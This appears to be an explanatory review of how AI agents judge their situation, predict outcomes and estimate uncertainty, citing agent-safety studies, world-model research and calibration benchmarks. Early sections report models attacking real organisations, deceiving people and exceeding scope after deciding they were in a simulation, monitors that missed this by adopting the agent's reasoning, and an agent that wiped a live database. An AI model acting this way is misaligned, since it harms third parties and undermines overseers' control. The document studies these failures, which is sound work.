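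Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It identified the company as real in 89% of its answers, but in 75% it also claimed to have permission, on the grounds that it could reach the company's site from the exercise and that the name matched. Extra evidence that the company was real therefore reduced the share of replays in which the model kept interacting with the site only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced this share to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

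When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 to assign probabilities to three explanations of what it was attacking, it gave an average of 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had agreed to take part, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

These results come from a handful of runs, and Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the answers. Replays also begin with the model's earlier misconduct in its context, which may encourage more of it. Anthropic also found signs in the models' internal activations of doubt that the models had not written down, but it considers that evidence weak.

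A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration does not explain everything. In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had enabled internet access on purpose, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of that evaluation, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It found similar results in other companies' models.

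Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a third diagnosis in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests. Monitoring would probably have helped, but a monitor can adopt the agent's false belief. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

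### Replications with newer models

Anthropic then built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by acting outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

The drop is large, but the absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in these exercises. It is therefore hard to tell from simulated tests whether a model drew that conclusion from good evidence or because it was convenient.

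Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. One possible cause is that the models train largely in simulations, so "this is probably a simulation" has usually been a correct guess. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used this guess to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour. More training on tasks where the right response is to accept failure seems to help. A version of Mythos 5 with this extra training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

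An agent with such a history can reasonably start with a high probability that it is being tested, but it should not treat that probability as permission to ignore consequences that may be real. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic's models should behave, says it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real" (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). This advice is likely to matter more in future. According to cheema, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that an internal sense of being tested had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

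### Records the agent does not see

An agent can know that it is working in a real system and has permission to act there, and still pick the wrong record. Suppose a user asks it to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the search tool only ever returns the first match. The agent will see one reservation even if there is another Sophia Silva.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, built 16 tasks of this kind, each with a search tool and one irreversible action. They varied how many records matched and how much the search revealed, and measured how often the agent acted without asking. They ran 36 older models, with 80 runs for each combination, and three of the newest: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. When only one record matched, the older models acted in 80% of runs and the newest in 96% to 100%. With two matching records, where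 acting was always premature, the results were:

| What the search returned | Older models acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| First match only | 79% | 93–100% |
| First match, plus a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| First match, with the limit stated only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| First match, plus a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The first row describes a limit that applies to any agent. If a search returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the agent knows no more about whether a second record exists than it did before searching. Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that if nothing an agent may read differs between two cases, it will act equally often in both until it asks someone. A more cautious prompt doesn't remove this limit. When the search returned only the first match,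 an instruction to do only what the user had authorised made most agents act less often, but the reduction was about the same with one record as with two.

The count is different because the agent can tell from it that a second record exists and that one more call would show it. Most of the older models skipped that call in most of their runs. The newest models always made the call and never acted afterward.

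What the user says can make an agent more or less likely to act when it shouldn't. In a second set of tasks, the agent was asked to delete or deactivate something, such as a folder, that the search showed still had one item attached. Older models went ahead in 67% of runs when the user didn't mention this, but in only 28% when the user wrongly said that it was empty. The false claim apparently prompted them to check the record. But when the user wrongly said that there was only one matching reservation, the share of runs in which they acted rose from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that older models check claims about the record they are about to change but accept claims about other records without checking.

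To test this in a longer task, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode to 87 tasks in a simulated shop. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 older models changed that person's account in 23% to 26% of conversations, depending on whether the simulated user could supply a street address. Two of the newest models did so in about one conversation in five. When the lookup returned both customers, the agents made fewer of these errors but often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best solution was a lookup that asked for a street address and returned an account only if it matched. The agents then had no wrong account to change, and they completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer.

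The researchers created these name clashes deliberately, so the error rates do not measure how often agents change the wrong account in practice. In a sample of tools published for agents, about two in five of those that cap their results did not indicate that more results existed. But nearly all of these tools returned at least ten records, enough to show both Sophia Silvas. The risk of missing a record is greater for long lists, such as a list of every database on a large server.

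### A live database in place of a disposable one

On July 28, 2026, a coding agent did something close to the database example. The developer had given the agent, Claude Opus 5, access to the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the opening of a Reddit post in which the developer says that the agent wiped the whole database within ten minutes.

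*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the post in more detail. The agent was repairing the database's structure with Prisma, a tool that needed a second, disposable database to work in. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from outdated files, which affected all 22 tables. The developer could recover most of the data from backups and other sources.

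Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that the tool wiped its disposable database at the start of every run, without asking for confirmation. Madden attributes such losses to the tools, a view that also serves Prisma's interest in promoting a new version that needs no disposable database. Based on the developer's account, the agent may have mistaken the live database for a disposable one, or it may have known which database it was but failed to predict that the command would empty it. In either case, comparing the two addresses before running the command would have revealed the problem.

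### What to verify before acting

Zhao and colleagues propose a standard for actions like these. Every claim that an action depends on must meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it, or the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. For deleting a database, the relevant claims are that it is the right database, that the agent is authorized to delete it, and that what the agent has observed is complete and up to date.

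The agent should identify a target by checking the target itself, since names and configuration files can be wrong. Madden describes a similar check in the new version of Prisma. Each database stores a marker that records the version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if the database has the version the change was written for. This would catch many mix-ups, but a test copy and a live database can have the same structure, in which case their markers would match. A "live" or "test" label that the agent cannot edit would distinguish them more directly.

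Access to a system does not imply permission to change it. Opus 4.7 treated access as permission until the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission and whether it covered a real company's system. It then conceded every time that it had no permission. An agent can ask itself the same questions, provided it concludes that it lacks permission when it can't identify who granted it.

The agent needs to know whether a search returned every match, and to retrieve the rest if it did not. If the tool doesn't indicate this, the agent has to ask a question whose answer can distinguish the candidates. In the simulated shop, the two newest models changed an account 14 times after raising doubt about whose it was. Ten of those changes followed an answer that could not distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

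Observations also go out of date. Suppose a check lowers the chance that a database is live to 0.05%, below the break-even point of 0.2%, and the company puts one test copy in a thousand into live use each day. The chance rises to about 0.15% after one day and 0.25% after two, at which point the agent needs to check again.

An agent can also overlook an instruction that is still in its context. Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope at points where Mythos 5 was close to a harmful action. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the two. A check is therefore best placed directly before the action that depends on it.

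## Predicting the possible outcomes of each action

Once an agent has worked out its situation, it has to predict what each possible action would lead to. Many research robots do this with a latent world model, which predicts a compact numerical summary of the next camera image instead of the image itself. A planner proposes several hundred sequences of actions, uses the model to predict one future for each, and picks the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to a picture of the goal.

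One prediction per plan is enough if each plan has only one possible outcome. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib et al., 2026) examines plans with several possible outcomes, some of them permanent.

### The average of two futures

In the paper's main example, a robot can reach its goal by crossing thin ice. It is equally likely to get across or to fall through and never get out.

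Developers usually train a world model to minimise its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the prediction and what happened. Suppose the robot is equally likely to cross or fall, and the model has to predict a single number that will be 1 if the robot crosses and 0 if it falls. If the model predicts 1, it is right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its average squared error is 0.5. Predicting 0 gives the same average. If it predicts 0.5, it is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is only 0.25. Training therefore pushes the model towards 0.5, the average of the two outcomes, although the robot will always either cross or fall.

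Training on the absolute error instead does not solve the problem. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) points out that the model then predicts the median, which is still a single prediction for two different futures.

*MDN-VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The average of the two routes runs through the obstacle. Adding uncertainty around that average route helps little, because a single bell curve wide enough to cover both sides still puts the highest probability in the middle.

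The formula for the action value averages the values of the possible next states. A planner with a single prediction instead calculates the value of the average state, which can be very different. For example, passing one metre to the left or right of a rock is safe, but the average of those two positions is on the rock.

On the ice, averaging the possible outcomes hides the danger of a fall. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from a predicted summary whether the robot had fallen. For moments just before a real fall, the classifier typically labelled the model's single prediction "not fallen".

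### The ice and the locked door

Suppose the robot has 50 steps to reach its goal. The direct route over the ice takes 10 steps, and a fall uses up all 50. The expected time is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps

A detour around the ice takes 20, so the robot should take it. Crossing would be better only if the chance of falling were below 25%.

The standard planner sends the robot across the ice because it doesn't predict the fall. It also scores outcomes by how close the robot ends up to the goal, not by whether the robot can still get there. Even if the planner predicted the fall, it could score a robot stuck in the ice five steps from the goal higher than one five steps into the detour.

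More computation cannot make up for the missing information. Chowdhury and colleagues prove this by comparing two environments. In the first, half the crossings end in a fall. In the second, every crossing succeeds, but its first step leads to a state whose summary is exactly the average of "crossing" and "fallen". A planner given only the average prediction receives the same information in both environments, so it has to behave the same way in both. With the numbers above, it wastes 10 steps in the first environment if it crosses, and 10 in the second if it takes the detour. When the researchers let the single-prediction planner consider at least 20 times as many plans, its average success on four tasks rose only from 59.6% to 61.8%, while their own method reached 81.4%.

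In the other example, a robot can reach the goal through either of two doors, and each route takes 10 steps. One door is locked, and each is equally likely to be the locked one. If the robot picks the locked door, it needs 8 more steps to use the other one, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked takes 2 steps. The robot can then go through the unlocked door and reach the goal in 12 steps in total.

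A planner that considers only fixed sequences of actions will never visit the switch, because "go to the switch, then to the left door" takes 2 steps longer than "go to the left door" and has no advantage over it. Visiting the switch is useful only in a plan with branches, where the robot's later actions depend on what the switch shows.

In the database example, asking a person is likewise worthwhile only if the agent acts on the answer. The plan to ask, then delete the database only if it is a test copy, is worth $78. The two plans that ignore the answer are worse than doing nothing: asking and then deleting the database anyway (−$922), and asking and then leaving it alone (−$20).

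### Sampling futures and scoring them by time

Chowdhury and colleagues call their method Contingent Latent Planning (CoLaP). It leaves the world model unchanged and adds three parts to the planner.

A small network called a sampler adds random offsets to the world model's single prediction to produce several different ones. In training, the sampler scores well if its samples land near the real outcome and differ from each other. The score is best when it produces each outcome as often as it really occurs. The sampler was trained on 5,000 episodes that the world model had not seen, because a model may memorise the outcomes in its own training data, and the sampler would then learn too small a spread.

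The CoLaP planner samples eight possible futures for each plan. It feeds each sampled state back into the model before predicting the next one, so a robot that has fallen in one sampled future should stay fallen in it. Huang warns that sampling every moment separately can produce a future in which the robot is left of an obstacle, then right of it, then left again. CoLaP also uses the same random numbers for every plan it compares, so that no plan looks better because of a lucky draw.

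The planner then scores each future by the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal, and averages the eight scores. A second network estimates the number of steps from any situation to any other. During training, its estimate for two consecutive moments of a recording must be at most one step. Its estimates must also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the estimate from A to C can never exceed the sum of the estimates from A to B and from B to C. Within these limits, training pushes all estimates up, to a maximum of about 50.

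In the recordings, robots fall through the ice but never climb out. The estimated time to fall in is therefore one step, but no recorded escape limits the estimated time to climb out, so it rises to the maximum. The network thus learns which outcomes are permanent without anyone labelling them. This works only because the estimates can differ between the two directions. If climbing out had to take as long as falling in, a fall could never add more than one step to the estimated time.

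The network learns only that no recording shows a way out of a hole, so it would treat the hole as inescapable even if the robot could climb out in a way that nobody had tried. This would make the robot too cautious. A trap that appears in no recording is more dangerous, because neither network has any data about it.

For branching, each candidate has a main plan and an alternative ending. After one or two steps, the planner sorts the eight futures into two groups by what the robot would observe at that point, and gives each group whichever ending reaches the goal sooner. Futures that look alike to the robot get the same ending, so the plan cannot rely on information the robot will not have. The robot carries out two steps of the main plan and then plans again. It never follows the stored alternative directly, but including it lets the planner account for the benefit of visiting the switch.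 Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that branching helps only if the useful observation comes before the irreversible outcome, such as falling through thin ice.

Eight samples are enough to detect a risk of one in two, since they miss it only 0.4% of the time, but they are far too few for the 2% risk in the database example. All eight sampled situations would be test copies 85% of the time, and the agent would then value deletion at +$100. If exactly one were a live database, the estimate would be about −$6,200. The correct value is −$902, which no set of eight samples can produce. The agent would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one live database. When an agent already knows about a rare outcome, it should list that outcome and weight it by its probability instead of relying on sampling to include it.

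### How well the method works

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine tasks, all of them simulated. Seven contain a hazard that permanently ends the attempt in about half of typical crossings, such as thin ice or a hole in a table. One has the locked door, and one has random pushes that do no lasting harm. The table gives the average success rates, with the tasks grouped by type:

| Tasks | Standard planner | One future, scored by time | CoLaP | Copying recorded behaviour |
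|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation and reaching (6) | 54.2% | 72.0% | 89.4% | 39.3% |
| Moving objects (3) | 27.8% | 16.8% | 21.5% | 44.2% |
| All nine | 45.4% | 53.6% | 66.8% | 40.9% |

The standard planner carries out five steps before planning again, while CoLaP carries out only two, so part of the 21.4-point difference between them could come from CoLaP planning more often. CoLaP beats the planner in the second column by 13.2 points, and that planner plans as often as CoLaP and uses the same time estimates.

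CoLaP did worse than the standard planner at moving objects, and both did worse than a policy that copied recorded behaviour. In one task, where a robot arm carries a cube over a table with a hole in it, CoLaP succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The arm fills most of the image, so the model's summary barely changes when the cube moves, and the planner drops the cube and copies the arm's position in the goal picture. In another task, the robot has to push a block around a pit, but the safe route takes more than the five steps that the planner looks ahead. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) similarly reports that such a model can guide planning only when the target is close to the end of the imagined sequence. Even with the hazards turned off, the planner with one predicted future solved only 19.5% of the pit tasks and none of the cube tasks, so better handling of risk could not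 have helped much.

To measure what each part contributes, the researchers used four tasks that a planner with one predicted future almost always solves when the hazard is turned off. The results were:

| Planner | One future | Eight futures |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by distance, no branching | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Scored by time, no branching | 67.9% | 88.9% |
| Scored by time, with branching | 70.1% | 91.4% |

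Sampling helps much more when the planner also scores a fall as a lasting failure. Eight futures add 21 points when the score is time, but only 6.5 when it is distance. Using more than eight did not help, as success was 90.4% with 16 futures and 87.9% with 32. The researchers chose tasks in which the hazard was the only serious difficulty, so the 91.4% success rate measures how well the method handles that hazard rather than how well it would do on robot tasks in general.

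Branching adds little here because the robot gets no warning before a fall. It matters more for the locked door. With the true simulator in place of the learned model, branching raised success on that task from 59% to 87%, and the robot visited the switch in 73.5% of attempts, whereas it never did without branching. With the learned model, CoLaP reached 71% success.

They also tried a more cautious score, CVaR, which here averages only the worst two of the eight futures. Without branching, it reached 58.1% across the nine tasks, compared with 60.0% for the plain average of the same futures. The plain average already counts a fall as the loss of the whole attempt, so extra caution may add little.

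The hazards in these tests were visible, stayed in one place and were common in the training data. The method still worked without retraining when the researchers changed the risk of a crossing from 50% to 25% or 75%, but they did not test rare risks. They also trained the sampler on extra examples of risky moments, which they identified from the simulator's record of the robot's position. To do this with a real robot, someone would have to know in advance where the dangers are.

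In many tasks, one prediction is good enough. *FF-JEPA* (2026) reports that futures in several standard robotics benchmarks hardly branch, and that randomly sampling intermediate goals seemed to harm planning in most of its test environments. The exception was a simulated basement, where a robot with a single fixed prediction could get stuck against a wall and then repeatedly receive the same useless intermediate goal.

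### Predictions written as text

An agent built on a language model can predict in words what an action would lead to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys such systems under the name "text world models". In the most common design, the agent proposes several actions, the world model describes what would follow each one, and a scorer picks the best. The world model may be a separately trained model or the agent's own language model with a different prompt. Other systems use the predictions only to check an action that the agent has already chosen.

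This kind of lookahead can help considerably. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) tested it in WebShop, the simulated online shop, with a separately trained world model. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, and that of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rose from 19.0% to 26.5%. The method required seven model calls per step.

Training improves predictions a lot. According to Li and colleagues, trained models predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time in simple text games, while models that only receive a prompt are unreliable. Accuracy can also be misleading, because a predicted web page may match the real one almost word for word but leave out the one product the user wants. The survey also mentions a test in which language models often missed side effects that spread through a company's computer systems. An agent needs to predict such effects when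 it is considering deleting a database.

*SafePred* (2026) uses a world model to look for delayed harm in particular. In its example, an agent cleans up log files, which causes no problem at the time but leaves a later audit unable to trace what happened. SafePred predicts short-term and long-term risks before each action and rules out actions that lead to dangerous states.

### Simulators that agents can consult

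An agent with a perfect simulator should do much better if inaccurate predictions were the only obstacle. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz et al., 2026) tested this with nine models that can read images, including GPT-5 and Llama 4. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, find their way through rooms, control a robot arm, and solve box-pushing puzzles. In one condition, they could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before doing it for real. In another, they did not know the copy existed.

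Access to the copy lowered the average success rate from 36.6% to 33.4%. Six of the nine models dropped by 4 to 8 percentage points, one stayed the same, and two improved by 1 or 2 points. GPT-5 used the copy in only 21% of tasks, although its success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89% when it had access. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in almost every task and lost 8 points overall. Instructing the agents to simulate before acting made the results even worse.

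Qian and colleagues found that agents often kept replanning after each simulation without making progress. Many also simulated only the action they already favoured and treated the result as confirmation. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, but this may be partly because they ran more on hard tasks. The researchers used GPT-4o to help classify the causes of success and failure, so the evidence about causes is weaker than the evidence about success rates. The tested models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

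Newer models have done better with a simulator. In *DynaDrive-Bench*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight agents, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, plan a user's day of driving in a simulated city with traffic jams, full car parks and appointments. Agents scored 0 for an unfinished day and up to 100 for a finished one, losing points for wasted time, lateness and extra spending. Their average score rose from 34.6 to 48.2 when they could preview candidate plans in a copy of the city that ran on forecasts. After testing the method with parts removed, Hu and colleagues attributed the gain to the simulation itself.

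Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from 38.3 to 62.5, and it completed 98.6% of days, up from 93.1%. But it was on time for only 77% of appointments, down from 95%. Without previews, the Claude models left as early as possible and often waited about an hour outside, so with previews they probably gave up some punctuality to avoid waiting. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user minds being late.

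These previews rely on a forecast, which again describes only one possible future. Hu and colleagues also tested a fixed schedule that was the best possible according to the forecast. It would have completed all 144 days if the forecast had been right, but it completed 78.5% of them in the simulated city, which had crashes and delays that the forecast did not include.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show exactly why one group of agents benefited and the other did not. The newer models are more capable. The driving method also has them compare several plans, while Qian and colleagues' agents often checked only one. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several competing possibilities.

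Advice from a world model can also change how an agent interprets a risk. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), a strategy game, such advice raised scores on average. One agent had mistaken a conditional probability of losing for a certainty. Its adviser corrected the mistake and had the agent spend its remaining gold on one fortified defender, which saved two cities. Another adviser recommended higher taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The agent lost some research as a result, but the advice was not necessarily bad, since a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger never arrives.

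### Foresight or a reminder

When an agent's own language model writes the predictions, it is less clear where any improvement comes from. WebDreamer, a system that has the model predict the result of each possible action on a website, raised GPT-4o's success rate on one benchmark from 26% to 37%. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, point out that the usual check, removing the predictions, also removes text about each action. That text might help even if the prediction in it is wrong.

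They therefore kept the planner the same and changed only the note it read about each action. Their test environment was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent has to find household objects and move, heat, cool or clean them. They collected 1,590 decisions, each with four possible actions, one of which could not be carried out at that moment. A planning program that knew where every object was calculated the best choice. Three open models then rated the actions, and the table shows how often each gave the best action its highest rating:

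| Note about each action | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Filler text of the same length | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| The model's prediction for a different action | 62.5% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
| The true result | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

True results in the notes helped the models and mismatched predictions hurt them, so the models were using the notes. But their own predictions helped no more than filler text. Most choices depended mainly on whether an action would work at all, and Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that could not be carried out. The two larger models made this mistake only about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they recognised were mostly ones they would have rated lowest anyway. Predictions from a better-informed source did help. Llama's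 accuracy was 5 points higher with Qwen's predictions than with no notes.

Chen and Chen then had the two larger models play 134 complete games. The share of games they won was:

| Method | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly, without rating actions | 74.6% | 77.6% |
| Rate actions, no note | 81.3% | 70.9% |
| Rate actions, with a reminder of past observations | 87.3% | 72.4% |
| Rate actions, with its own predictions | 90.3% | 76.9% |
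| Rate actions, with true results | 88.8% | 77.6% |

Here Qwen's own predictions helped it as much as the true results did, even though most of them were wrong. When it predicted finding the object it needed in a new place and went there, the object was there only 32% of the time. That is still twice the rate for first visits without predictions, so the predictions contained some useful information about where things are usually kept. They also indicated which places Qwen had already searched, and it returned to them less often. With the predictions attached to the wrong actions, Qwen won only 76.1% of games.

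Chen and Chen conclude that imagining a result mainly restates what the agent already knows, at the moment it needs that knowledge. The reminder in the third row contains no prediction, yet it produced two thirds of Qwen's gain. This supports their explanation, but the difference between the reminder and the predictions is only four games. The results for Gemma are weaker. It played worse when it rated actions than when it acted directly, and predictions only brought it back to about its original level. Both models played a simple game with fixed rules and looked one step ahead, so stronger models or longer predictions could give different results.

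An agent should not treat its own prediction as evidence. Suppose it imagines deleting the database and describes a server with more free space and no complaints. That description is based on the agent's existing belief that the database is 98% likely to be a test copy, so the chance that it is live is still 2%. Writing out the consequences can still help the agent notice a possible $50,000 loss from deleting now that it might otherwise overlook.

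The agent could learn what the command does by trying it on a copy of the server. In the case of the personal website, this would probably have shown that the tool empties whatever database it receives. But it would not show whether anyone needs the data, because the copy contains the same files whether or not the original is live, and no customers depend on the copy.

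## Estimating the error in a value and correcting the highest one

After an agent predicts the results of its options, it has an estimated value for each. Some estimates are based on thousands of similar cases and others on almost none, but the agent can't tell which from the values alone. If it picks the option with the highest estimate, it will often pick one it has overestimated, so it needs some idea of how far off each estimate could be.

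### Signs that an estimate is weak

Developers can train an ensemble, a group of models for the same task, each from a different random start or on a different sample of the data, and compare their estimates. The estimates end up close together where data is plentiful, because every model has to fit that data, and tend to spread out where it is scarce. A wide spread is therefore a sign of knowledge uncertainty.

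This fails if all the models make the same mistake. Suppose each model's error has a shared part, with a standard deviation (typical size) of 3, and an individual part, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The models will agree to within about half a point, although each is typically off by 3. Adding more models averages out only the individual parts. Shared mistakes are likely when developers use similar data and training methods. For example, the leading Go programs all misjudged rings of stones, so comparing two of them would not have revealed the error.

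In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict whether an agent built on it would complete each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models instead reviewed finished work with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

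An agent can also measure how far the present case is from its training data, for instance by finding the most similar recorded situations and counting how often the action it is considering appears in them. The result depends on which features the agent compares. A live database and its test copy may look almost identical because they have the same tables and nearly the same size, yet the results of deleting them differ by $50,100. A harmless change, such as different lighting in a camera image, can make a familiar scene appear far from the training data.

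A third check compares an agent's stated probabilities with what happened. If the agent is well calibrated, events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Researchers often group predictions into probability bands and report the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, called the expected calibration error. Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25.

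Well-calibrated predictions aren't necessarily useful. If 2% of databases are live, an agent that gives every database a 2% chance of being live is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones to leave alone. Researchers therefore also measure how well the predictions rank successes above failures, usually with AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration can also be good on one kind of task and poor on another.

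### How well agents predict their own success

Language-model agents mostly overrate themselves. Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to judge finished changes to a program. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for a prediction before the agent began a command-line task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and 87 remained after an audit. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) covers question-answering agents.

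| Agent | Task | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Changing a program, judged afterwards | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Changing a program, judged afterwards | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Changing a program, judged afterwards | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Command-line tasks | about 86% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Command-line tasks | about 80% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Open conjectures | 62% | 10% |
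| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions | 98% | 82% |

The model settled nine open conjectures, which is remarkable, but its own probabilities implied that it would settle 54. Part of the gap may come from selection, because the model chose the conjectures itself and was more likely to choose ones whose difficulty it had underestimated.

The gap is not universal. On the question-answering tasks, Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests plain questions, Claude Opus 4.6 had a calibration error of about 0.07, close to a human tester's 0.05. Agents can also be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted that a set of programming tasks would take it 72 minutes on average, but they took 17.5.

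A more capable model can be worse calibrated. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a frontier model succeeded more often than a 32-billion-parameter model (72% versus 66%), but its calibration error was twice as large.

Models can overestimate the chance of success more after seeing a finished solution. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, a model with the task description and access to the existing code, but no solution, estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main risk. After seeing a plausible-looking solution, it estimated 82%, and the solution failed. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered the average overestimate from 39 to 26 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude.

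For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered the probabilities of good and bad solutions by the same amount, so it did not improve the ranking. Recalibration, which uses past predictions and their outcomes to learn a correction from stated to realistic probabilities, cut the model's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. But the model's AUROC was only 0.58, so its recalibrated predictions are presumably near 35% for almost every task. Such predictions are right on average but barely help in choosing which solution to trust.

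Rankings are more useful in some other settings. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use these ratings to decide which conjectures to spend computing time on, but not to predict how many proofs will result. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for three ways of asking agents about their confidence.

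Training can make an agent's stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matches its results. The agent learned earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that a readout of the model's internal activations predicts success more reliably than the text the model writes.

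Overconfidence leads to bad choices even when an agent reasons well from its own estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered older models contracts that paid $1 if they solved a programming task and cost them $1 if they failed. The models could solve half of the tasks. Their decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but they overestimated those chances and so accepted too many contracts. After seeing their failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 declined more often and earned more, while GPT-4.1 barely changed.

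In the database example, suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that it has found a test copy. It calculates that deleting the database immediately is worth $95 and asking first is worth $80. But if 1% of the databases it is this sure about are actually live, deleting is worth −$401 and asking is worth $79.

### The optimizer's curse

When an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if the agent's estimates are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision-maker who takes such estimates at face value should expect the chosen action to turn out worse than estimated.

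Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is 0 on average, but the highest of the three is not:

1. The difference between two of the estimates has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is 2/√π, or about 1.13.
2. For any three numbers, the gap between the highest and the lowest is half the sum of the three pairwise differences. The average gap is therefore 3 × 1.13 / 2, or about 1.69.
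3. The errors are symmetric around 0, so the highest estimate is on average as far above 0 as the lowest is below it. That is half the gap, or 0.85.

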